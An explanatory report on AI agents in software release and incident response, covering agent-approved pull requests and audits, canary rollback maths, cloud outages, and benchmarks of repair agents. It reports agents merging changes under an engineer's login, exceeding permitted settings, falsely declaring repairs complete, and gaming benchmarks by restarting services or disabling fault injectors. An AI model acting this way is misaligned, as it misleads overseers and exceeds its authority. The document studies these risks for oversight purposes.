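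These limits are sensible, and an auditor can see at once that Copilot gave the approval. Bashi's records had no such indication. But the limits depend on the security of the accounts that control them. An agent with an administrator's login, as in Manji's sessions, might be able to switch the feature on for itself.

One product may also end up checking its own work. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. GitHub doesn't say in the September announcement whether Copilot's approval can count on a change that Copilot wrote. A team that wants an independent check should find out before it turns approvals on.

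### What auditors ask about a change

Bashi began asking who had approved its changes because it was preparing for SOC 2, an audit in which an outside accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data and systems. Potential customers wanted assurance about their confidential documents. Under the relevant criterion, CC8.1, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. The criterion doesn't require a second person to review changes, according to *Who Approved This?*, but Bashi had chosen to offer such reviews as its evidence.

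*Trust Services Criteria* (2020), which the accountants' body AICPA publishes for SOC 2 audits, says that applying the criteria takes judgement. A company describes its own controls, and the auditor checks whether they are suitable and whether the company follows them. Pull requests have become a natural source of evidence because they keep the discussion, tests and approval of a change together. GitHub's *Demonstrating end-to-end traceability with pull requests* (2023) recommended them for this purpose before agents opened many pull requests.

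US rules on financial reporting are narrower, applying to software only where a company's accounts depend on it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers of most public companies must assess each year whether their controls keep the accounts reliable, and most large companies must also have an outside auditor examine those controls. Corporate Compliance Insights quotes guidance from the US securities regulator that managers need to evaluate only the general computer controls that other financial controls rely on. For the online shop, these would include controls on changes to the code that records sales, but probably not on a new banner on the home page.

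PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard US auditors follow for this work, shows why they care about program changes. Suppose an auditor last year tested the shop's program that automatically matches payments to orders. If the program hasn't changed, and the controls over program changes and access still work, the auditor can rely on that test without repeating all of it. That is hard to justify if anyone's agent can alter the program under someone else's name. KPMG lists excessive administrator access and poor separation between development and live systems among the causes of material weaknesses, the most serious failings in these audits.

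Under the standard, auditors must also test a control directly and can't infer from a lack of errors in the accounts that it works. Likewise, a lack of reverts doesn't show that code review works. These rules don't require a person to read every line of code, but a company that relies on human approval as a control must be able to show that people gave it. Meta avoids the question by always sending code covered by Sarbanes-Oxley to a human reviewer.

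### Vercel's process and Ona's click

Companies that let agents approve changes disagree about how to satisfy SOC 2. Phamous and colleagues argue that compliance frameworks require a consistent, auditable process, which need not include manual review by a colleague. They say Vercel remained compliant throughout its trial. They also argue that the records improved, because 52% of the earlier human approvals had no explanation, while the classifier gives a written reason for every label.

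At Ona, which sells software for running coding agents, an agent can approve a low-risk change, but a person always clicks the merge button (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). Ona treats that click as the approval for SOC 2. To count as low risk, a change must be under 1,000 lines and must not touch any of five areas, including database structure, login and permission rules, and CI. A senior manager must approve any change to these criteria or to the agent's instructions, and switching to another model counts as a change of policy.

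The click adds little time. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it fell from 4.1 hours to 1.1 after Ona introduced the policy, although Ona also changed how it assigned reviewers. Stark gives no figures on faults.

However, the click doesn't provide separation of duties. Stark describes engineers merging as soon as the agent approves, while the work is still fresh in their minds, so the person who clicks is usually the person who opened the pull request. Ona's policy makes somebody accountable for each change, but it doesn't require a second person. At 4,149 merges in four weeks, or about 96 per contributor, a click is also weak evidence that anyone looked carefully.

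Ona's policy is also more exposed than Vercel's to the problem at Bashi. Clicking the merge button records which account merged the change, but an agent may be using that account. From September 28, Manji's account made 317 merges, and agent sessions had issued or scheduled at least 286 of them. Ona could show that people made its merges only if it kept agents from using its engineers' logins. Vercel's agent approves changes in its own name, so its approvals are not recorded as a person's.

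Vercel's reading fits the SOC 2 criterion better, because the criterion requires controlled approval but doesn't specify the method. However, a consistent process can still be a bad one. A classifier that wrongly labels 8% of security changes as low risk will do so consistently and give a plausible reason each time. An auditor would have to judge whether the process suits the risk, and companies are still unsure how auditors will decide. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, RK asked other users of the compliance software Vanta whether any had passed an audit with no human approver, and what evidence the auditor had wanted.

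Under either reading, a company has to describe what it does. If Bashi told an auditor that a second person approves every change, it could not support that statement, given the 71 approvals. Manji plans to disclose them in the company's description of its system, which is honest and probably also safer.

### Who reviews agents' changes in public projects

Public projects have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged pull requests from agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for people's pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. Projects seem to have trusted agents' work too readily at first, then returned to their usual review habits.

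Whether that counts as proper oversight depends on who reviewed the changes. In the same study, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to review 40.1% of the agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's do if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Treating the developer as the author seems closer to the purpose of separating duties, since a developer who asked for a change already wants it to go in. Differences in counting may also help explain why another study, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found a recorded human review on only about 30% of agents' pull requests.

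The outcome of a pull request shows even less. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 agent pull requests from popular projects, after trying to remove those that only bots had reviewed. Of the 364 that merged, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for a correction or made one, and another 5.5% had too little evidence to classify. As at Socket, reviewers may have said nothing because the code was good or because they reviewed it carelessly. Rejections were no easier to interpret, since only 35.7% followed a visible failure by the agent and 33.1% had no visible reason.

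The pattern also varied by agent. Reviewers had corrected 29 of the 49 merged pull requests from Copilot but only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues think the projects' review habits explain much of the difference, so it doesn't mean that Codex wrote better code.

These studies also can't classify a change unless they can tell that an agent made it, so they might miss many. Manji linked 657 of Bashi's 786 pull requests to agents, but only 229 of those carried an explicit marker. The other 428 came from Manji's account without one, and a researcher who relied on markers would have counted them as human work.

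## Automatic rollback at Stripe and the AWS outage of October 2025

Release software handles a merged change the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Companies built this automation before agents could run a pipeline, so its record shows how much protection the release stage offers without an agent deciding what to roll back.

Changes made by Slack, the workplace-messaging company, triggered 73% of the incidents that affected its customers. By January 2025, after a year and a half of work on safer deployment, Slack had cut the hours of customer impact by 90% from their peak. Measuring from the peak exaggerates the effect of any programme, because an unusually bad period tends to pass anyway, but luck alone probably doesn't explain a fall this large.

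### How Stripe releases and withdraws a change

Stripe handles online payments, so a faulty release can stop other companies from accepting money. In its annual letter for 2023, Stripe (2024) describes how a change reaches customers. Stripe first runs about 1.4 million tests. It then installs the new version in a mock system with artificial traffic and checks that the version works and can be safely rolled back. Next, a single live machine runs the new code with a small share of real traffic. Stripe raises the share to 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% and so on, pausing along the way.

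Throughout the release, software monitors 55,000 metrics. If any of them looks abnormal, the software takes the machines with the new code out of service and sends their traffic to machines that still run an older version. This is quick because nobody has to reinstall anything.

paddo reports that Stripe deployed its payments interfaces 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments (18%) because they failed their checks. Stripe's own description of its release process includes neither number, and paddo doesn't say which year they cover, so both remain unconfirmed. The letter mentions about 400 deployments of core services on a typical day, whereas 5,978 a year is only 16 a day. The figures probably cover different services or define a deployment differently.

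Even if the 18% is right, it could reflect accurate checks or oversensitive ones, because nobody has published the share of false alarms. Suppose the checks catch every faulty release but also reject 5% of the good ones. About 257 of the 1,100 rollbacks would then be false alarms. If the checks rejected 15% of good releases, about 861 would be. Stripe could measure how often the checks reject good releases by occasionally sending a version identical to the current one through the whole process, since any rollback would then be a false alarm.

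Stripe was available 99.999% of the time in 2023, which allows for about five minutes of failure in a year. Tests, backup systems and on-call engineers all contributed to that result, so it doesn't show how much rollback achieved. On February 8, 2024, Stripe's checks missed a faulty change, which reached 1% of its most critical traffic and caused failures for six minutes. The three worst-affected businesses had 39, 15 and 12 payments fail. Because Stripe released the change gradually, it didn't reach the other 99% of that traffic.

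The automatic checks may also cover less than the letter implies. Stripe's *Staff Software Engineer, Deployment Platform*, an undated job advertisement, describes work to extend the detection of abnormal behaviour to earlier release stages and make it the default for all supported types of service.

### How long a canary takes to reveal a fault

In a canary comparison, the release system randomly assigns requests to the old and new versions and counts the failures on each. It then calculates how much the failure rates could differ by chance if the versions were equally reliable. If the new version fails more often than chance can reasonably explain, the system rolls it back. Otherwise, it sends the new version more traffic.

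If the online shop's canary receives 1,000 requests a minute and 0.5% of requests normally fail, it should have about five failures a minute. That number varies by chance, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of √(1,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 2.23. The shop rolls back when the failures exceed the expected number by three standard deviations.

A bug doubles the failure rate to 1%. After t minutes it has added 5t failures, while the standard deviation has grown only to 2.23√t, because random highs and lows partly cancel out. The excess reaches three standard deviations when 5t = 3 × 2.23√t, which gives t = 1.8, so the shop can detect the bug in about two minutes.

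A bug that adds one failure in every 10,000 requests adds only 0.1 failures a minute. The same calculation gives about 4,500 minutes, or just over three days. In general,

t = z²p(1 − p) ÷ (nd²)

where z is the number of standard deviations, p the normal failure rate, n the canary's requests per minute and d the rise in the failure rate. Because d is squared, a bug 50 times smaller takes 2,500 times as long to detect.

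The small bug also does more harm before anyone can detect it. It causes about 450 extra failures in three days, hidden among some 22,000 ordinary ones, while the large bug causes about nine in its two minutes. Sending the canary ten times as much traffic would reveal the small bug in seven and a half hours, but after about the same number of extra failures, because detecting it takes the same number of requests. Starting with a small canary therefore mainly protects against large faults, which could otherwise ruin thousands of purchases in the minutes before a rollback.

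These times are optimistic because they mark the point at which the average result reaches the limit, when the alarm would have gone off in only about half of cases. The shop would need about five days for an 80% chance of detecting the small bug. The calculation also assumes that the shop knows its normal failure rate exactly. If it instead compared the canary with an equally small group of servers running the old version, the large bug would take about five minutes to detect.

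Companies differ widely in how long they wait. According to paddo, Amazon takes most of a week to bring a change to all its regions, while Vercel releases a change to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. If 5% of the shop's traffic is 1,000 requests a minute, a six-hour stage at 5% can reveal a bug that adds one failure in about 2,800 requests. On Vercel's schedule, the one-in-10,000 bug would typically be detected only in the last of those stages, when half of all users already had the change.

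### Faster alarms and false alarms

The shop could react sooner by lowering its limit, but even a limit of three standard deviations would produce false alarms. If the shop checked each two-minute period separately, a good version would exceed that limit about once in 300 periods, or two or three times a day.

Watching more metrics makes this worse. Suppose Stripe applied the same limit to each of its 55,000 metrics and the measurements followed a bell curve. About 74 metrics would exceed the limit by chance at every check. To keep the risk of a false alarm across all the metrics to 1% per check, Stripe would need a limit of about 5.1 standard deviations. Detection would then take nearly three times as long, about five minutes for the large bug and nine days for the small one. The actual increase is smaller because many metrics rise and fall together. Stripe doesn't explain how it sets its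 limits.

Watching so many metrics still helps a company catch failures that barely change the overall rate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a purchase in yen, and the new version breaks all of them. The overall failure rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which takes about 45 minutes to detect. A separate count for yen would show three failures in a row within about three minutes, which is very unlikely to happen by chance if the normal failure rate is 0.5%.

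False alarms do more harm than forcing a repeated deployment. Intercom's *The safety of speed* explains why the company, which sells customer-service software, pages an engineer when its pipeline rejects three releases in a row before they reach production. While the pipeline is blocked, small changes pile up into a large one, which is harder to check and diagnose. Engineers who see many false alarms may well also start overriding the real ones. PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers, considers a gate that raises many false alarms worse than no gate, but that goes too far for a gate that occasionally prevents a disaster.

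Rollbacks are less disruptive when they are routine. According to Google Cloud, a Google team that suspects a fault in a new release rolls it back first and investigates afterwards, and nobody treats the rollback as criticism. Google also advises teams to practise a rollback if they haven't done one for a few weeks. A team that can reverse a release easily and safely can tolerate a more sensitive alarm.

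A canary can't catch a fault that its metrics don't measure, whatever limit is set. If the shop charges a customer £9.06 instead of £9.05 and the payment goes through, the payment registers as a success. Comparing the two versions also fails when the new one damages something they both use. If it overloads the shared database, the old version slows down too, and the difference between them may disappear. A canary also can't reveal a fault that both versions already contain, such as the one AWS had in October 2025.

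### How AWS deleted a live address

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, also relies on automatic rollback. Graphite, which sells code-review tools, quotes the AWS engineer Clare Liguori as saying in 2021 that when a deployment causes a problem, the pipeline has usually started rolling it back before the on-call engineer logs in. But the outage of October 19 and 20, 2025 didn't begin with a faulty deployment.

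AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the software that maintains DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. DNS translates a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in separate groups of data centres and apply the plans. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

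Two of the Enactors, here A and B, then interfered with each other:

1. Enactor A checked its plan, began applying it and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. Enactor B started a cleanup that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
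5. The cleanup deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and so removed every address behind DynamoDB's name.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which process finishes first. DynamoDB's machines were still there, but from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time nothing could look up their addresses.

The missing plan left the system in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply the next plan, which should have repaired the record. AWS doesn't explain exactly why, but the Enactors may have needed the deleted plan for their comparison. The three copies of the Enactor protected AWS against the loss of a data centre, but they all ran the same code on the same records, so the same mistake affected all three.

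Rolling back the Enactor software probably would not have helped. AWS describes the defect as latent, meaning it went unnoticed until the unlucky timing exposed it, so an earlier version might well have contained it too. A second check at the moment of writing would have stopped Enactor A, and a rule against deleting a plan in use would have kept the addresses. Agents that share a codebase run a similar risk if they read its state, work for an hour and then act on what they read.

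### Why recovery took most of a day

AWS engineers needed 50 minutes to identify DNS as the cause. By 1:15 a.m. they had used temporary fixes to reconnect some internal services and had repaired tools they needed for the rest of the work. They had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., and customers regained access over the next 15 minutes as outdated copies of the record expired. Until then, customers also couldn't open support cases. According to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), the outage disabled the messaging service Signal for hours.

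Restoring the addresses ended the original fault, but full recovery took almost 12 more hours. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, uses a manager program that must regularly renew its connection to each physical server. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so connections lapsed during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew so many connections that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new requests and restarting selected machines to clear the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. the manager had reconnected to every server.

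New virtual machines could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic, use automatic health checks to remove broken machines. The checks alternated between failing and passing on new machines whose settings were delayed, so the automation kept removing working equipment and bringing it back. This overloaded the checking system, which then took still more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal, which ended the connection errors.

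AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when its health checks fail. An automatic rollback system needs a similar limit, or faulty measurements could cause it to withdraw a large part of a healthy service at once.

Automatic health checks similarly prolonged an outage at Microsoft. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a failure of several AI services in Sweden on September 29, 2026. Health checks restarted any server that couldn't reach a database. The database was healthy, but a surge of traffic had used up the available network connections. The checks therefore restarted overloaded servers, which left fewer to handle the work. Adding servers and computing power didn't solve the problem. The service began to recover more than five and a half hours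 after the failure started, when engineers changed the health check so that it no longer depended on the database.

### A staged release that failed at Azure

The Azure Front Door outage of October 29, 2025 followed a staged release that worked as planned. Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to its customers' applications from more than 200 sites. When a customer changes a setting, the service sends the new configuration to a few test sites and then to larger groups of sites. The release continues only if each group stays within strict limits on errors and delays. If every stage passes, Azure saves the configuration as the "last known good" copy, which an automatic rollback would restore.

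Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain why this failed. A sequence of customer changes, processed by two versions of Azure's control software, produced a faulty configuration. The servers loaded it without trouble, and every stage passed its health checks. The servers crashed later, when a background task tried to clear old configurations from memory. By then the faulty configuration had spread worldwide and become the last known good copy. mohitmishra786, in *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, a personal blog post, says that engineers had to edit that copy by hand instead of returning to it.

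The crash stopped the process that controlled each server, and restarting it meant reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about 4.5 hours. The Stack reported that Microsoft needed more than eight hours to fully resolve the outage. A team may therefore still have a long outage if it tests only whether it can restore an old version, and not how long its servers take to start with that version.

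Azure has since made its servers finish all the work on a new configuration before they report success, so that a crash shows up within ten seconds at each stage. It also added stages and longer waits. After the outage, a customer's change took about 45 minutes to spread everywhere, up from 5 to 10 minutes. The slower rollout is safer for customers as a group, but worse for one that urgently needs to correct a setting or block an attack. To recover some of the speed, Microsoft planned a separate process, called Food Taster, that loads each configuration first and handles no customer traffic. If the configuration crashes Food Taster, the servers keep the old one.

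People can also bypass a safeguard that works. Three weeks earlier, on October 9, the same protection system had blocked another faulty configuration, but engineers bypassed the system while manually cleaning up stuck data. The resulting outage affected about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa.

Engineers can't start a rollback until they know which change to reverse. In another incident, which Microsoft dates to September 30, 2026, an earlier change had slowed a networking service. The slowdown caused an outage only when a large number of delayed updates resumed together. Monitoring detected the problem within 13 minutes, but engineers took about three more hours to connect it with the earlier change. They started the rollback 80 minutes after that, and it ended the outage within an hour.

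### Which changes a team can undo

A rollback restores old code, but the new version may already have affected data, money or other people's devices.

| Change | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Code behind a feature flag | Turn off the flag | Data that the code wrote while the flag was on |
| Configuration | Restore the previous settings, if a good copy exists | Crashed servers that take hours to restart |
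| Database migration | Reverse the change if no data is lost, otherwise restore a backup | Gaps where customers added data after the backup |
| Sent messages and payments | Send a correction or a refund | Messages people have read, bank fees and lost trust |
| Apps installed on phones | Publish a new version | Faulty copies on phones whose owners don't update |

A database migration changes how a database stores its information. Some, such as adding an empty column, are easy to reverse, while others destroy information.

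Payments have to be repaired separately, and as paddo points out, a team has to write the code for a correcting transaction before that code is needed. The shop should also record which version handled each payment. If a faulty canary release overcharges 5% of customers, the shop can then find and refund those customers.

Phone apps are harder to correct than websites because a company controls its servers but not its customers' phones. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes the advantage of installing new software on a company's own servers over updating it on each customer's computer. The shop can put a risky feature in its app behind a flag that its servers control, and turn the feature off without waiting for an app update. Its servers must also keep accepting requests from old versions of the app, perhaps for years.

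### Why a dropped column can defeat a rollback

Suppose the shop's database stores each order's total in a column called "amount", rounded to two decimal places. That doesn't suit yen or Kuwaiti dinars, so a new version of the shop uses a column called "minor_units", which holds a whole number of pence, yen or thousandths of a dinar. The release copies the old totals into the new column, drops the old column and starts a canary.

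The canary shares its database with the old version, which still serves 95% of customers. As soon as the release drops the "amount" column, the old version can no longer find the totals, so its order pages fail. If the new version works, the canary looks better than the old version. If the new version has a bug, rolling back sends everyone to code that needs the missing column. Restoring a backup would bring the column back but lose any orders placed since, unless the shop could recover them separately.

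The shop can avoid this by adding the new form before removing the old:

1. Add "minor_units" and leave "amount" alone. The old code ignores the new column.
2. Release code that writes every new total to both columns but still reads "amount".
3. Once every server writes to both, copy the older totals across and check that the columns agree.
4. Behind a feature flag, start reading "minor_units" while still writing to both.
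5. When the new column has worked for long enough, stop writing to "amount".
6. Drop "amount" after removing all the code that uses it.

Until the fifth step, the shop can turn off the flag and return to reading "amount", which still has every total. From the fifth step on, rolling back is unsafe even though the column still exists, because a restored version that reads "amount" would find no totals for recent orders. The shop should therefore delay the fifth step until it is confident that it won't need that version again. If the monthly reports use the totals, the trial should also include a full month of accounts.

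This method takes several releases and keeps two copies of the data for weeks. That is tedious for a small business that could shut down its system for ten minutes at night, but a payments company can't easily shut down. Stripe's databases handle more than five million queries a second, and it migrates their data without taking them offline.

Agents could reduce the effort of the extra releases, since much of the work is repetitive. But an agent assigned to clean up code may assume the old column is unused and drop it too soon. Meta's RADAR classifies deleting dead code as safe, and Git can restore deleted code. Because Git can't restore the contents of a dropped column, the shop should let an agent prepare the last step, dropping the column, but not run it.

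## Tests of agents that repair live services

Automatic rollback can withdraw a release whose measurements look bad, but it can't handle a service that fails days after a release or because of a setting in another system. On-call engineers have usually dealt with those failures, but companies now sell agents that investigate a failure and choose a repair, such as a rollback, a restart or a configuration change. Researchers test these agents by breaking a running system and asking them to fix it.

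### How researchers break a service and judge the repair

Most of these tests use Kubernetes, software that starts, connects and restarts the many small programs behind an online service. AIOpsLab and ITBench, two test environments from 2025, run applications on Kubernetes and introduce a fault. The agent reads measurements and logs, then issues commands to change the system. According to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every program is running afterwards, and ITBench if the alert clears.

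An agent can meet the second standard without repairing anything. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeatedly restarting programs would clear the alert in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems. In both environments, an agent could also find the program that injects the fault and switch it off.

SREGym, a test environment, hides the fault injector from the agent. It has 90 problems, ranging from a wrong network port to a failing disk, and can add brief, unrelated disturbances to distract the agent. The agent first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model marks against nine yes-or-no questions. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdict matched a human expert's 95 times. The agent then repairs the system, and software checks whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy.

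The 2025 problems soon became fairly easy for agents. Clark and colleagues included 34 of them in SREGym, and Stratus, an agent that some of the same researchers had built, repaired 83.3% of them using Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 13 problems of new kinds, it made a successful repair in only 59.0% of runs, and it both repaired the problem and diagnosed it correctly in only 17.9% of runs.

Incident-Arena, published in October 2026, has only 20 problems but checks repairs more strictly. Agents have an hour and limited permissions. After an agent finishes, the test sends the service three more minutes of traffic to see whether it stays healthy. It also restarts the affected program or triggers the fault again, and verifies that the agent has not damaged protected data and has changed only permitted settings.

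### One fault and a plausible wrong repair

One SREGym problem uses a demonstration online store called Astronomy Shop. The injector removes an environment variable (a named setting that a program reads when it starts) from the store's front end, the part that customers see. Without that setting, the front end can't send the requests it needs to, even though the programs behind it are healthy.

An agent typically issues about 20 commands to inspect the system before it changes anything. In this case, the store was broken because its front end lacked a setting, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus blamed another program's low memory limit, which was plausible because a shortage of memory is a common cause of crashes. It raised the limit successfully, but the store stayed broken. Claude Code blamed a monitoring tool.

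An agent could have found the fault by tracing a failed customer request to the front end and comparing the front end's settings with those of an earlier version. It could then have restored the variable, restarted the front end and checked that customers' requests succeeded. If the variable had disappeared in a recent release, the agent could also have fixed the store by rolling back that release, without knowing which setting was missing.

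The higher memory limit is also an unnecessary change to a healthy program. SREGym doesn't check for such side effects, so an agent that later restored the variable could get full marks even if it left the memory limit raised.

### Finding the cause and restoring service

Several tests measure only whether an agent can find the cause of a failure. Artificial Analysis (2026), which evaluates AI models, published results in May for ITBench-AA, a test that uses recorded evidence from 59 failures. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. The test penalises agents for naming extra suspected causes. Longer investigations didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored about 46%.

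A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a correct repair. In SREGym, agents that found the cause restored the service in 68% to 89% of cases, depending on the agent and the distractions. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) tests this step separately on 302 incidents. Fu and colleagues cite its finding that between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid repair.

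Agents also restore services that they have misdiagnosed. Without distractions, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5% of SREGym's problems but both correctly diagnosed and repaired only 54.8%. About 30% of its successful repairs therefore followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent saw that the failure continued and tried something else. In other cases it recognised a symptom and applied a familiar remedy without understanding the cause. That may be good enough in an emergency, but the fault can return if the remedy only suppressed the symptom.

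Distractions reduced Claude Code's diagnostic success from 72.6% to 62.6%, while its repair rate stayed at about 76%. A company that judges an agent only by whether it restores services could miss such a decline in diagnosis.

### Restoring service without new damage

Incident-Arena ran ten recent models on its problems, for a total of 3,000 trials. The service was healthy at the end in 71% of them, but only 38% also passed the safety checks. (Some totals in the paper's text and tables disagree, so the breakdown of failures is approximate.)

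The gap between 71% and 38% includes several kinds of failure. In many trials, the repair failed after a restart or when the fault was triggered again. In 448 trials, about 15% of the total, the agent changed a setting it wasn't permitted to change. Most of those settings were in a different part of the system from the fault, and 51 were protected database settings. Unauthorised changes aren't always harmful, but they are a concern in an agent that can act without approval.

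*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) measures harm more directly, by counting previously healthy services that got worse after a repair. When a language model acted directly, it restored service in 64% of trials, but 25.6% of the healthy services deteriorated. A system called GuardedAct, which limits the model's choices and tries each action in an isolated copy first, restored service in 87.4% of trials, and only 5.2% of the healthy services deteriorated. The tests covered few kinds of fault, since they used only five scenarios, each repeated 100 times.

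Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench (2026), a rare test that compares automated systems with people at repairing databases. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, and the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. The newest models might do better, but an agent would have to repair about five times as many problems as that system to match the administrators.

Unnecessary repairs are harder to measure. Of the benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, only ORCA-bench fully grades agents on healthy systems, where the right decision is to change nothing. But it uses recorded data, so agents can't make repairs. These tests therefore can't show how often an agent would restart or roll back a healthy service.

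### Doing it again

A single success doesn't show that an agent is reliable, so Fu and colleagues also estimate how often a model would repair the same fault three or five times in a row.

| Model | One attempt | Three in a row | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 17.3% | 10.4% |
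| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | 9.6% | 4.4% |

The estimated chance of three or five successes in a row is the model's success rate on each problem raised to the third or fifth power, then averaged across the 20 problems. If GPT-6 Astra had a 59% chance of success on every problem, it would succeed three times in a row 20.5% of the time (0.59³). The calculated figure is twice as high because the model's successes were concentrated in certain problems. In 15 attempts at each problem, it repaired three of the faults every time and never repaired four others.

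A company might therefore want to let an agent handle only the faults it repairs reliably, but the company would first have to identify the fault, which is much of the agent's job.

More reasoning effort made little difference to the success rate. Among eight models tested at the same five levels of effort, the rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The average cost of an attempt more than doubled.

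### Agents that declare success too early

In Incident-Arena, agents usually started the right repair quickly, after a median of 3.3 minutes. Even when an agent took every action in the reference solution, it passed only 59% of the time. In about half of these failures, the service hadn't recovered when the agent stopped, often because the original fault had left a backlog of work or damaged records. In most of the others, the agent made a further change that broke a safety rule. For example, some agents raised the number of database connections to a suitable level and then past the permitted maximum.

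On the problems with more than one fault, agents also carried out only part of the solution in 595 trials. They declared the work complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether an agent's report could be trusted. They set up a database fault that came back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it based the report on one test write to the database, which happened to succeed in the moment before the fault returned. A company should therefore use separate software to measure recovery over several minutes and not rely on the agent's report.

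### A proposal to put a model inside coded limits

One way to control an agent is to let it recommend an action while ordinary software decides whether to allow it. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes this for deployment. In its design, a model compares a canary release with the old version and recommends promoting, pausing or rolling back the canary. The model also gives its evidence and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

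A policy engine then applies written rules. It allows a rollback if the release is still a canary and the model's confidence is above 0.8. Otherwise it refers the decision to a person or blocks the rollback. It also blocks promotion when the canary's error rate is more than 2% above the old version's.

Agents gain authority in four stages. They first give advice, then act with approval, then roll back canaries that receive up to 20% of traffic, and finally can also promote releases. To leave the first stage, an agent must be right in at least 85% of 30 recommendations. This sample is small, so an agent that got 26 right could have a true accuracy of only 70%.

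The sample code is also flawed because it checks the model's confidence before the hard limits. When a canary breaks a limit and the model's confidence is low, the release waits for a person, whereas a simple rule would have rolled it back immediately.

Baqar and colleagues' evaluation is too weak to support their design. They describe a migration of a web application but call the results "anonymized/simulated", and their table and text give different figures for every measure. Average recovery time falls from 65 minutes to 48 in the table, but from 72 to 41 in the text. The table reports one blocked policy violation, and the text reports none. Separating the recommendation from the permission is still a good idea, but these figures can't show how well it works.

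### What AWS's and Microsoft's agents may do

AWS's Ops Agent, recently renamed from DevOps Agent, starts investigating automatically when an alarm or ticket arrives. It then proposes an exact operation, the system to change and the steps to undo the change. AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve". The customer also sets the agent's maximum permissions. AWS's guide, quoted in Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, calls these permissions a "ceiling" because each approved operation gets only the access it needs.

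In AWS's own demonstration, the agent took four minutes to link a database slowdown to a recent deployment. It suggested either adding database capacity or rolling back the deployment. A person still had to choose between them, because adding capacity would keep the new feature but cost more and leave the inefficient code running.

By default, a new Azure SRE Agent from Microsoft runs in Review mode, in which it asks before changing Azure systems. But Microsoft's *Run Modes* lists Autonomous as the default for each incident response plan, which sets out how the agent handles a type of incident. The same document recommends Review for production incidents, so a team that accepts the default for those incidents goes against Microsoft's advice.

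The agent's permissions provide a second safeguard. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the agent has read-only access until the customer gives it a role that allows changes. If a team grants that role and leaves its response plan in Autonomous mode, the agent can restart or reconfigure a live service without asking. It can't run delete commands or read stored passwords and keys, but it can run a command that grants access to other accounts if its role permits that. A team should withhold that permission, since the agent could use it to weaken the controls on itself.

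In July 2025, Microsoft required approval for every action the agent took on a customer's behalf. The newer defaults are an example of the gradual growth in authority that Barnes and colleagues warn about.

Neither company's documentation gives a success rate for repairs. Stakpak's *AWS DevOps Agent Review* (2026), a trial by another software vendor, found that the AWS agent identified three faults within minutes and proposed a fix for each. One trial can't show how often the agent is wrong, and the faults in this one (such as a bad health check) were simpler than many in SREGym.

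### Results from everyday work at OpenAI

Companies rarely publish success rates for agents working on their own systems. OpenAI did so in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), reporting that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

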